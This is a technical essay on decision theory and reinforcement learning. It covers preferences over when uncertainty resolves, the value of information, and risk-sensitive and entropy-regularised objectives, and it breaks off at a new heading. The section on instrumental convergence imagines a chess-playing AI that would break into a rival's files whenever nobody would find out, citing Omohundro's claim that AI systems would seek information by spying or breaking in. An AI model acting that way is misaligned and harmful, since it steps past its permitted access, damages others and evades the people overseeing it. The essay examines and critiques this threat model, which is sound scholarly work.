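Bradley and Stefánsson argue that avoiding information can be rational, because a chance may be worth having in itself. In an example they take from the economist Peter Diamond, someone must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie and prefers to toss a coin so that each has a fair chance. To keep the procedure fair, the giver should avoid learning how the coin landed before deciding who gets the good on heads and who gets it on tails. They argue that if it is reasonable to value fair chances, it is also reasonable to avoid such news, and that citing the avoidance as proof of irrationality begs the question.

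This shows that an agent can have good reason to care when uncertainty resolves, but it doesn't give the square-root agent such a reason. The giver's news arrives before a choice and would spoil what the choice is meant to achieve, while the square-root agent has no choice to make and its formula places no separate value on chances. One could supply a reason by including the wait in the outcome, so that 12 after a period of doubt is a different outcome from 12 known in advance. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar move for chances, and concede that it may satisfy the letter of Consequentialism more than its spirit. But Reduction then rules out very little, since almost any timing preference can be redescribed as a preference between outcomes.

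Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, also defend caring about the interval but reject the Kreps–Porteus account of it. They distinguish primary satisfactions, which come from an outcome however likely it was, from secondary satisfactions, which depend on what a person knows beforehand. The hope that comes with an undrawn lottery ticket is a secondary satisfaction, and it gives the holder a reason to want a late draw. Pope and Selten locate the fault in the substitution axiom, also called independence.

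One of their objections is that timing should matter less and less as an outcome approaches certainty, and that the Kreps–Porteus theory cannot deliver this. They reason that the theory values a gamble as the probability-weighted average of utilities that depend on the outcome and the resolution date. If the date stops mattering for sure outcomes, it then stops mattering for gambles too. The recursive formula does not work that way when it compares dates, as the 0-or-12 gamble shows. Let p be the chance of the 12:

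Early news: (4p + 2(1 − p))² = 4 + 8p + 4p²

Late news: 4 + (p√12)² = 4 + 12p²

Timing premium: 8p(1 − p)

The premium is 2 when p is ½, 0.72 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 1, so it shrinks as Pope and Selten require. This doesn't answer their broader objection that hope and dread depend on the whole range of possible outcomes, so an agent that feels them may have no reason to obey the independence axiom at any date.

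### Where the reward axioms exclude it

Of the five axioms from which Bowling and colleagues derive reward, four are those of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A mean that t happens first and the prospect A follows. For all distributions A and B over histories, and every t, the axiom requires indifference between two mixtures:

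1/(1 + γ) of t·A with γ/(1 + γ) of B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) of t·B with γ/(1 + γ) of A

If γ is 1, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" must be exactly as good as one between "t, then B" and "A". The discount factor may also vary with t. For an expected-utility agent with utility u, multiplying both sides by 1 + γ and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − γu(A) = u(t·B) − γu(B)

The difference u(t·A) − γu(A) is the same whatever prospect A follows t, so it can serve as the reward r(t), and u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A). The axiom makes rewards add up. It isn't what rules out a timing preference, although its name suggests otherwise, because it concerns which of two prospects the agent postpones and does not directly restrict preferences about when the agent learns which one it will get.

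The independence axiom excludes the Kreps–Porteus agent because Bowling and colleagues apply it to whole histories. In one history, the agent sees heads early and receives 4 and then 12. In another, it sees heads late and receives the same amounts. The square-root agent values either history at 16 if it is certain, and likewise values each tails history at 4. Independence then implies that replacing early histories with late ones in a fair mixture doesn't change the mixture's value. But the mixture of early histories is worth 9 and the mixture of late ones is worth 7. Kreps and Porteus avoid this contradiction by requiring independence only among gambles that resolve at the same date. Applying it across dates reintroduces Reduction.

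An agent that gets a fixed reward for seeing the coin early can satisfy all five axioms, and it would give something up for an early look even if the coin had two heads. The recursive agent would give up nothing in that case, because its premium is zero when the result is certain.

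## Information an agent can act on

The value of information is the expected best result with the news minus the best expected result without it. The news lets the agent choose the best action for what it has learned, instead of one action to cover every case. For the recipient with the shop's offer, the two figures were 65 and 50, so the early toss was worth 15. For an expected-utility agent, this value is never negative, unlike a timing preference, which can be positive or negative.

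### Why free news cannot hurt an expected-utility agent

I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for news that costs nothing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) credits an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners. Skyrms's version of the proof, in *The Value of Knowledge*, relies on convexity, which the shop's offer illustrates.

Let p be the probability of heads. If the recipient declines the offer, the expected payoff is 100p. If the recipient accepts, it is 130p − 50(1 − p), or 180p − 50. Both are straight lines in p, because the expected utility of any fixed action is a probability-weighted average. Let B(p) be the higher of the two lines at each p. It follows the "decline" line up to p = 0.625 and the steeper "accept" line after that. The maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so B is convex.

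News moves the agent from p to some new probability q. The agent does not know in advance which q it will reach, but the possible values average out to p. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

E[B(q)] ≥ B(E[q]) = B(p)

The left side is the expected result when the agent chooses the best action after getting the news, and the right side is the best expected result when it chooses without the news. The early toss moves p from ½ to either 1 or 0, so the left side is ½ × 130 + ½ × 0 = 65, compared with 50 on the right.

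An agent that gets news can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The value of the news is zero when nothing it could reveal would change the agent's choice, and positive otherwise.

Skyrms shows that the proof holds if the agent's present probabilities equal its expectation of its later ones, even if the agent could not state what it learned as a fact. The result therefore also covers an agent that receives no outside information and only thinks a problem through, which Good called "dynamic probability".

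### Better and worse signals

News is often a noisy signal. David Blackwell showed in the 1950s how to compare two signals without knowing what decisions they will be used for. One signal is at least as informative as another if a person who sees only the first could produce the second by adding random errors. Every expected-utility agent then does at least as well with the first signal in every decision problem, and no weaker condition guarantees this.

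Suppose that the recipient gets a report on the coin instead of seeing it:

| Accuracy of the report | Expected gain from accepting after "heads" | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 22 | 11 |
| 100% | 30 | 15 |

The recipient always declines after "tails", so the value is half the gain after "heads", or zero if accepting would lose money. Anyone who has the 90% report can turn it into the 80% report by reversing one report in eight at random, so no agent could do better with the 80% report than with the 90% report. The 60% report carries information about the coin, but it is worthless to this recipient because it never changes the decision.

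Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, one test may always detect heads but sometimes report heads when the coin landed tails, while another never reports heads falsely but sometimes misses it. Which test is better depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the agent.

### A means to almost any goal

Good's theorem holds whatever the utility function measures, so it applies both to an agent that wants money and to one that wants to win at chess. This makes information a natural example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal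 drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro expects such systems to seek information too, "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

Good's theorem covers only free information, meaning information the agent can get without lowering its utility. Most of the methods on that list use resources or cause harm, but this matters to the agent only if its utility function includes it. The chess robot loses nothing by breaking into a rival's files if doing so uses no resources and nobody finds out, so by the theorem, it has a reason to break in whenever the files might change a move. An agent whose objective counts the harm would weigh it against the value of the information, which has an upper limit. No signal about the coin,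 for example, is worth more than 15 to the recipient.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects to a step in arguments of this kind. It separates three claims about AI agents, each harder to establish than the one before: that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, that many agents are therefore likely to pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

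Good's theorem shows that free information helps with almost any goal, and that an ideal expected-utility agent would accept it when it might change a choice. The theorem does not show how much such an agent would give up, risk or damage to get information that is not free. Thorstad reports Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect the agent to preserve its options, preserve its current aims and leave less of the future to chance, but not much else. Gallow's list does not include gathering information. This is compatible with Good's theorem, because information is usually not free, and whether it is worth getting depends on what the agent wants.

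Thorstad's point is weaker against an agent like the chess robot, which by assumption values nothing except winning. How far a real agent would go depends on what else its training has led it to value, which can't be determined from Good's theorem or the convergence thesis.

### When an agent refuses useful news

Good's proof requires more than free information. Observing something must not change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry for Abbott, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect that it will learn and choose sensibly. Someone who expects a brain parasite to make them believe the opposite of what an experiment shows has good reason not to run it.

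The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the test is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only the opaque box. If the agent could look inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because doing so would add $1,000 either way. It foresees this and treats it as a sign that the opaque box is probably empty. A free look would therefore lower the agent's expectation from $900,000 to $101,000, so it refuses to look.

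A timing preference can also outweigh usefulness. The recursive agent with φ(x) = x² values the 0-or-12 gamble about 0.82 higher with late news than with early news. Now let the agent stake its sure 4 on the coin when the 4 arrives. A correct guess returns 4.9 at the last step, and a wrong one returns nothing. After an early toss the agent already knows the answer, so it gains 0.9 whichever way the coin lands. The recursive formula gives:

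Early toss, stake on the known result: √(½ × 16.9² + ½ × 4.9²) ≈ 12.44

Late toss, no stake: about 12.49, as before

Late toss, stake on heads: √(½ × 16.9² + ½ × 0²) ≈ 11.95

Staking on tails before a late toss is even worse, at about 9.17. The agent therefore chooses the late toss with no stake and passes up a certain gain of 0.9. Being able to use the news adds only about 0.78 to the value of the early toss, too little to offset the 0.82.

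If early news lets the agent gain g, the early value is √((10 + g)² + 36), which equals the late value when g is about 0.95. The agent refuses the early news if g is smaller than that. An agent that maximises expected return would give up as much as g of expected return for the same news.

Good's argument fails here because this agent would be worse off seeing the coin early and ignoring it than with a late toss. For a recursive agent that always prefers early resolution, seeing the news and ignoring it is at least as good as not seeing it, and acting on it can only help. Good's conclusion therefore holds for all such agents as well as for expected-utility agents.

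Economists call a taste for news that the agent cannot use an intrinsic preference for information. A signal that arrives early resolves part of the uncertainty early, so an agent that always likes early resolution also likes every such signal. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) recursively applies the two most common families of models that depart from expected utility. If the agent must also weakly prefer early resolution, both families almost reduce to the Kreps–Porteus formula. With few exceptions, the other agents in these families would prefer not to receive some early signal.

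Some agents dislike news only when it is partial. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies agents that do not care when uncertainty resolves, as long as it all resolves at once. An anxious student may not want to receive an exam grade one question at a time. Dillenberger cites an experiment in which people committed a fixed sum to each of three successive investments. Those who would hear every result invested less on average than those who would hear only the final total.

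Faruk Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which Dillenberger uses as an example, can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent weights shortfalls below its certainty equivalent v twice as heavily as gains above it. The agent receives 12 if two fair coins both land heads, and nothing otherwise.

Both coins revealed together: ¼(12 − v) = 2 × ¾v, so v = 12/7 ≈ 1.71

Second coin alone, after a first head: ½(12 − v) = 2 × ½v, so v = 4

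First coin revealed, then the second: ½(4 − v) = 2 × ½v, so v = 4/3 ≈ 1.33

Hearing about the coins separately gives the agent two chances to be disappointed, which lowers the gamble's value to it by 0.38. It would therefore refuse to see the first coin alone even if acting on that result would add a sure 0.3 to its payoff, though it would not refuse to see both together. Dillenberger proves that, within this recursive framework, agents prefer one-shot resolution if and only if they always value perfect information above any partial signal. For a broad class of these agents, splitting a gamble into suitable stages can bring its value arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

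Other agents refuse free evidence because of what they would do with it. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that the gains from good evidence do not always offset the risk of misleading evidence. Buchak's theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, but multiplies it by r(x) instead of by its probability x. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, work with r(x) = x² and a lottery of 100 tickets:

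| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The safe option is worth 1,000 to the agent, and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 ≈ 990, so it prefers the safe option. Suppose someone offers to reveal, for free, whether the agent's ticket is among the first 11. If the ticket is not among them, the options pay the same, but if it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000 ≈ 1,653 and the agent will switch to it. Accepting the news therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, so the agent would pay up to about $10 not to be told.

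This refusal depends on the agent being unable to commit to a plan. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a theory in which agents stick to their earlier plans restores the rule that one should always look, although somewhat trivially. Such an agent could accept the news and still keep the safe option. Commitment would not help the φ(x) = x² agent, because it objects to knowing early, not to what it would do next.

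### Hidden actions that look like a timing preference

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and think useful news is useless. Ergin and Sarver give the example of a student who is waiting for a school place and must buy a house. The student prefers school b to school a, but b may not have a place. Let the student's utility be 10 at b with a house nearby, 8 at b with a house near a, 6 at a with a house nearby, and 3 at a with a house near b. If each school is equally likely, a student who learns the result before buying expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. A student who has to buy first does best with a house near a and expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. The student would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of utility to learn the result early. An official who sees only the school rankings, which put b first wherever the house is, might conclude that the student wants to know early just for the sake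 of knowing.

Kreps and Porteus had already given their own preferences a similar interpretation in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (1979). A hidden action can reproduce the square-root agent's values for the 0-or-12 gamble exactly. Take an ordinary expected-utility agent that privately prepares for its two payments just before the first one arrives. It chooses a weight a for the sure 4 and a weight b for the final payment x, subject to a² + b² = 1. Its utility is a√4 + b√x. The best choice depends on what it knows:

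| What the agent knows | a | b | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final payment is 12 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 4 |
| The final payment is 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The coin has not landed | 0.76 | 0.65 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |

An early toss gives this agent an average utility of 3, and a late toss gives √7. If x were certain, the agent's best utility would be √(4 + x), the square root of the total, so squaring converts these utilities into sure amounts. The early toss is worth 9 and the late one 7, the same values as for the recursive agent. In general, the best choice yields √(4 + d²), where d is the expected value of √x, and this is the square-root agent's aggregator W.

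The two agents differ only in their unobserved actions. If someone fixed the weights a and b in advance, the agent with the hidden action would be indifferent between the two tosses. The recursive agent has no such weights and would still prefer the early toss.

Ergin and Sarver prove that any preference for early resolution that satisfies their axioms can be represented as if the agent takes a hidden action after the early news and before the late news. The action can be mental. For example, a student who finds two schools hard to compare may want to know whether both have places before comparing them, since the effort is wasted if only one does. An AI agent that reasons between steps can likewise save effort by planning only for the outcome that occurred.

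Hidden actions cannot explain a preference for late news. An expected-utility agent's value from any fixed hidden action is linear in the probabilities, so its value from the best action is convex and Good's proof applies. If an agent pays to delay free news, an observer can rule out useful preparation as the reason, but not a preference for late resolution, the other causes of refusal, or the possibility that somebody else will react to what the agent knows. If an agent pays for early news, an observer may never be able to tell from its choices between early and late tosses whether it has a timing preference or a private use for the news. To separate the two, a tester has to control what the agent can do, store or compute between the two dates.

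## Risk-sensitive training with discounting

An agent trained to maximize expected return can do well on average and still occasionally fail catastrophically, because expected return weights a disaster only by its probability. In medicine, finance, robotics and driving, engineers often want to account for more than the average, so they replace expected return with a measure that also depends on how widely returns are spread. A common choice is the exponential certainty equivalent. Applying it at every step with discounting gives the agent a preference over when uncertainty resolves.

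### The nested exponential objective

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, define the value U of a state by

U = r + γ (1/κ) log E[exp(κU′)]

Here r is the current reward, U′ is the value of the next state and κ is the risk coefficient (β in the paper's notation). The agent is risk-averse when κ is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. At κ = 0, the ordinary average is used. When κ is close to zero, the certainty equivalent of a return R is roughly E[R] + (κ/2) Var[R], so a negative κ penalizes variance. For example, a return of 0 or 10 with equal odds has mean 5 and variance 25, so κ = −0.01 gives a certainty equivalent of about 4.88.

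They prove that this formula assigns exactly one value to each state under a given policy. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most d. The certainty equivalent never falls when the values rise, and adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to it. The two certainty equivalents therefore also differ by at most d, and discounting shrinks the difference to at most γd. Repeating the calculation makes any two starting guesses converge. Policy iteration, which alternates between valuing the current policy and switching to the action that scores best, never lowers the values and converges to the best achievable ones. Both results hold for either sign of κ.

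Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested an approximate version of the method. In a grid task where the shortest path runs beside a cliff, agents took an average of 17.0 steps at κ = −0.01, 15.45 at zero and 15.0 at κ = 0.01. In a diabetes simulation, the agent with κ = −0.01 kept blood glucose stable, while a standard risk-neutral agent caused fatal hypoglycaemia in the simulated patient. They also trained agents to manage share portfolios and tested them on prices from 2021 to 2023. All three agents with negative κ made money, while all four with zero or positive κ lost at least half their money. However, a competing method that learns the whole distribution of returns earned 47%, while the version of their own method that they had selected in advance earned 22%.

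These tests provide little evidence about the exact formula. A single sampled transition gives a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average, so the program uses an approximation. Once its model of the environment is accurate, its value estimator does ordinary expected-value learning on the reward κr − γH, where H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The program then divides by κ to return to reward units, which gives r − (γ/κ)H, so unpredictability raises the score when κ is negative. (The division is worked out here from the published update rule.) An agent trained this way may behave cautiously, but its caution would not show that it had learned the nested exponential values.

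With κ = −1/θ, the objective is the Hansen–Sargent form. Hansen and Sargent's *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2014, a reprint of a 1995 paper) formulates a discounted control problem with this kind of risk adjustment. Jacobson (1973) had formulated the adjustment without discounting, and Bouakiz and Sobel (1985) and Whittle (1990) had treated a discounted version. QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, which includes code, writes the second term as β(2/σ) log E[exp(σU′/2)], so its β is γ here and its σ/2 is κ. The form is now an active subject in machine learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much simulated data an agent needs to learn under this objective, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning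 from a fixed set of recorded data.

Researchers choose the nested form mainly for convenience and consistency. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the nested form always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, whereas applying the certainty equivalent once to the whole return can produce plans that the agent later abandons. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, add that nested measures are usually hard to interpret. For example, a designer could easily miss the timing preference in the formula.

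### How the coefficient changes with the date of the news

We derive the timing result from the formula above. The agent receives a single reward X, at step 2, and learns its value at either step 1 or step 2. CE_κ[X] denotes (1/κ) log E[exp(κX)].

Late news: the value at step 1 is γ CE_κ[X], so the value today is γ² CE_κ[X]

Early news: the value at step 1 is γX, already known, so the value today is γ CE_κ[γX] = γ² CE_κγ[X]

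The last equality holds because (1/κ) log E[exp(κγX)] is γ times (1/κγ) log E[exp(κγX)]. The agent therefore applies the coefficient κ to late news and κγ, which is closer to zero, to early news. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the certainty equivalent rises with the coefficient unless the outcome is certain. The agent therefore prefers early news when κ is negative, because κγ is then higher than κ, and late news when κ is positive, because κγ is then lower.

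For a reward of 0 or 10 with equal odds and γ = 0.9, the calculation at κ = −0.5 is

Early: 0.81 × (1/−0.45) × log(½ + ½e^−4.5) ≈ 1.23

Late: 0.81 × (1/−0.5) × log(½ + ½e^−5) ≈ 1.11

| κ | Early news | Late news | Preferred timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.23 | 1.11 | early, by 0.12 |
| 0 | 4.05 | 4.05 | neither |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 6.99 | late, by 0.12 |

The risk-averse agent would give up 0.12 of reward now to learn the result one step sooner, even though it cannot use the information, while the risk-seeking agent would give up the same amount to avoid learning it early. Risk-seeking objectives matter in practice because some methods for training language models also favour high-variance results.

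As risk aversion increases, the premium for this reward rises and then falls, from 0.09 at κ = −0.1 to 0.14 at κ = −0.3 and 0.03 at κ = −2. It is small near κ = 0 because the agent is nearly risk-neutral. It is also small at very negative κ because the agent values the reward at close to its worst outcome, regardless of when the uncertainty resolves.

A longer delay has a larger effect. If the news arrives at step m and the reward at step n, the same derivation gives a coefficient of κγ^(n−m). With γ = 0.99 and κ = −0.5, a reward at step 100 that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 has an average discounted value of 1.83. The agent values it at 1.08 if the news arrives at step 1, more than double the 0.50 it assigns if the news arrives at step 100.

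Some versions of the objective put the discount inside the exponential, as r + (1/κ) log E[exp(κγU′)]. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that this is the original objective with κγ in place of κ. The coefficient is then κγ for late news and κγ² for early news, so the direction of the preference does not change.

The approximate method they tested also creates a timing preference, but for a different reason. It gives a risk-averse agent a credit of (γ/|κ|)H at the step before a coin lands, where H is the coin's entropy, and an early toss brings that credit forward. For a fair coin with κ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, the gain from an early toss is about 0.12, and it would be the same if nothing depended on the coin.

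### When the preference disappears

Without discounting, κγ equals κ and both versions have the same value. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses this undiscounted form to train teams of agents that each see only part of their environment. Its step-by-step calculation gives the same answer as a single certainty equivalent of the total reward. The answers match because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the agent can average over each step's uncertainty in turn.

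A static objective also removes the preference, even with discounting. It applies the certainty equivalent once, to the discounted return γ²X, and that return is the same whichever day the coin lands. Both versions are worth 1.35 at κ = −0.5 and 6.75 at κ = 0.5.

To calculate the static value step by step, the agent has to change its coefficient over time. Following earlier work by Hau and colleagues, Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that it must use κγ^t for uncertainty that resolves at step t. In the example, the agent applies κγ to γX, an amount known in advance, when the news is early, and κγ² to X itself when the news is late. Both calculations give γ² CE_κγ²[X].

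The shrinking coefficient means that the agent grows less and less sensitive to risk. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the original κ remains after 500 steps. If someone restarted the calculation at that point with the full κ, the agent might reject the plan it had been following. The nested objective avoids this by holding κ fixed, and holding it fixed is what creates the timing preference. (All of this takes γ as a pure discount. Reading it as the chance that the episode continues leads to a different calculation.)

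Jonnalagadda and colleagues also bound the gap between the two objectives, and their bound limits the timing premium. For a fixed policy, the static value equals the certainty equivalent the agent would assign if it learned the whole future today. The gap is therefore what a risk-averse agent with the nested objective would give up for complete and immediate news that it could not use. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

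|κ|γ / [8(1 − γ²)(1 − γ)²]

With κ = −0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the premium is 0.59, compared with a largest possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 622, which is more than the largest possible return of 100, so it does not rule out a large premium for long horizons.

### Training against a wrong model

An engineer may arrive at the exponential form without thinking about risk at all. Agents often train in a simulator that differs from the world in unknown ways. One remedy is to make the agent mistrust the simulator's probabilities, as a Hansen–Sargent agent does. In effect, an opponent changes them to hurt the agent but has to pay for each change. If p is the simulator's distribution and q is the opponent's, the agent's value for a gamble X is

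min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/|κ|) × relative entropy of q from p }

For negative κ, this equals (1/κ) log E_p[exp(κX)]. The equality follows from a formula of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, on which Jonnalagadda and colleagues base their approximation. The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(κX) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

For the reward of 0 or 10 with late news and κ = −0.5, the opponent lowers the chance of getting 10 from 50% to 0.67%. The expected reward falls to 0.07, and the opponent's penalty for changing the odds adds 1.31, for a total of 1.37. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.81 gives the 1.11 in the table.

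The same picture explains why the risk-averse agent wants early news. An early toss at step 1 decides between 9 and 0, because the agent has already discounted the reward by one step. A late toss at step 2 decides between 10 and 0. The opponent faces the same penalty per unit of change in both cases but does less damage with the early toss, so it changes the odds less and leaves a 1.1% chance of the reward. From today's perspective, the nested objective discounts the opponent's penalty along with the rewards, so late interference carries a smaller penalty. With positive κ, the opponent becomes a helper that raises the odds of good outcomes, and late help carries a smaller penalty for the same reason.

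As κ becomes more negative, the opponent's penalty for changing the odds shrinks, and in the limit the agent plans for the worst possible outcome. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, credits Coraluppi and Marcus with connecting the exponential objective to worst-case planning in 1999.

Other forms of robust training use no penalty and follow the maxmin rule, with a fixed set of plausible models in place of the opponent. Strzalecki gives a simple test that separates this rule from the exponential. Let I(X) be the certainty equivalent that the agent applies at each step. The agent is neutral to timing exactly when

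I(γX + k) = γI(X) + k

for every gamble X and every sure amount k that the model allows. If the left side is always at least as large, the agent prefers early news. Adding k to every outcome adds k to the exponential certainty equivalent, as the test requires. But scaling the outcomes by γ does not simply scale the certainty equivalent, so the exponential fails the test when γ is below 1. The maxmin rule passes because neither change affects which model is worst.

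Strzalecki's results for the main rules are:

| How the agent treats unknown probabilities | Preferred timing |
|---|---|
| Worst expected value over a fixed set of models (maxmin) | neutral |
| Worst expected value plus a penalty for departing from a preferred model | early, unless the rule reduces to maxmin |
| Worst expected value after dividing by the agent's confidence in each model, with no negative utilities | early, unless the rule reduces to maxmin |
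| A curved function averaged over the models' expected values (smooth ambiguity) | depends on the curve |

The exponential belongs in the second row, with relative entropy as the penalty. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) shows that recursive agents that dislike uncertainty and satisfy a monotonicity condition must use a penalised rule of this kind, which includes maxmin as a special case. In Strzalecki's setting, an engineer who wants all of those properties is therefore choosing between neutrality about when news arrives and a preference for early news.

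Strzalecki's comparison assumes that the agent is equally unsure about the probabilities at every step. A robust agent that trusts its simulator less for distant events might favour an early toss only because it trusts the odds of that toss more. An observer could mistake this for a timing preference.

### Worst outcomes and worst shares

Pure worst-case training values a gamble at its worst possible outcome. If the reward is either 0 or 10, the gamble is worth 0 no matter when the agent learns the result. Revealing the result in stages doesn't change this value, because the worst of several worst cases is the worst case overall.

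Many engineers prefer a milder measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If a reward is 0 with probability ¼ and 12 otherwise, the worst half of outcomes is split evenly between 0 and 12, so its average is 6. In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) train trading agents on a family of nested measures that includes CVaR. They point out that multiplying by a discount factor before applying these measures gives the same result as multiplying afterwards. The step-2 reward is therefore worth γ² CVaR[X] in both the early and late versions, so moving all of the news by one step does not change its value.

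Splitting the news does make a difference. Suppose an agent receives 12 at step 2 if a machine works. The machine has two parts, and each fails independently with probability ¼. The agent learns about both parts at the same step, or about one at step 1 and the other at step 2. It uses the average of the worst half at every step. Leaving discounting aside, its values are:

| | Both results together | One result at a time |
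|---|---|---|
| The machine stops only if both parts fail | 10.5 | 9 |
| The machine stops if either part fails | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first row, the chance of losing the reward is 1/16, which is one eighth of the worst half of outcomes, so the reward is worth ⅞ × 12 = 10.5 when the results come together. When they come separately, the agent values the reward at 6 after a first failure and at 12 otherwise. A first failure has probability ¼, which is half of the worst half, so the reward is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9 at the start. The agent would give up as much as 1.5 in reward to avoid hearing about one part early.

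In the second row, the chance of losing the reward is 7/16. Those losses make up seven eighths of the worst half of outcomes, so the value is 1.5. If the results arrive separately, a first failure is worth 0 and a first success is worth 6, and the worst half of those outcomes averages 3. The agent would now give up as much as 1.5 in reward to learn one result early.

CVaR is itself a maxmin rule, which explains both the neutrality and the exceptions. The average of the worst half of outcomes equals the lowest expected value under any model that at most doubles each outcome's probability. When both results come together, the worst such model doubles the chance of losing the reward, from 1/16 to 1/8 in the first row and from 7/16 to 7/8 in the second. When the results come separately, it doubles each part's chance of failing, from ¼ to ½. In the first row, where the reward is lost only if both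 parts fail, the chance of losing it then rises to ¼, which is worse for the agent than 1/8. In the second row, where one failure is enough, it rises only to ¾, which is better than 7/8.

Strzalecki's theorem is consistent with this because its definition of early news involves moving a whole gamble from one date to another. When the probabilities are known, the usual definition also covers news that reveals only part of the answer. Strzalecki notes that rules weighting outcomes by rank, as CVaR does, can be neutral under the theorem's definition but have no uniform preference under the usual one. With discounting and a negative κ, the nested exponential favours earlier news whether it is complete or partial.

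Applying CVaR once to the total return would remove the effect of splitting, but the agent might later abandon its own plan. In an example from Coache and colleagues, an agent moves up or down twice and tries to minimise the average of the worst tenth of its losses. Its best plan is to go up and then down. Under this plan, the worst tenth consists of a 1% chance of a loss of 2 and a 9% chance of a gain of 1, for an average loss of −0.7. If it planned to go up twice, the worst tenth would average 0. But in one of the states it may reach after the first move, the worst tenth averages 2 if it goes down and 0 if it goes up, so it abandons the plan. An agent that uses nested CVaR plans from the start to go up twice and never has a reason to change.

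## Training with entropy and KL penalties

The exponential formula also appears in training methods that were not designed with risk in mind. Many developers reward an agent for randomness in its choices or penalize it for drifting from an earlier model. Both practices lead to a value that resembles an exponential certainty equivalent with a positive coefficient. In risk-sensitive training, a positive coefficient meant a preference for uncertainty to resolve late. Whether it does here depends on whether the exponential is applied only to the agent's own choices or also to the environment's randomness.

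The entropy of a choice is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and log n if it takes each of n actions equally often. An agent trained with an entropy bonus maximises its average reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy, where τ is the temperature. If Q is the value of an action, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), and the choice as a whole is worth

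V = τ log Σ exp(Q/τ)

Researchers call this a soft value because it approaches the highest Q as τ shrinks to zero. With τ = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. Its average reward is 0.73 and the entropy adds 0.58, so V is 1.31.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is another name for relative entropy. Developers of language models often subtract β times the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list the problems this penalty is meant to reduce: drifting language, over-optimisation of the reward, and forgetting. If π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to each action, the soft value becomes

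V = β log Σ π_ref exp(Q/β)

This is the exponential certainty equivalent of Q with κ = 1/β, taken over the actions the reference model might choose. The agent picks the action itself and incurs a penalty for favouring the good ones, so there is no gamble. If the reference model chooses evenly among n actions, the result is the entropy version minus the constant β log n, so most of the analysis applies to both.

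### Control as inference

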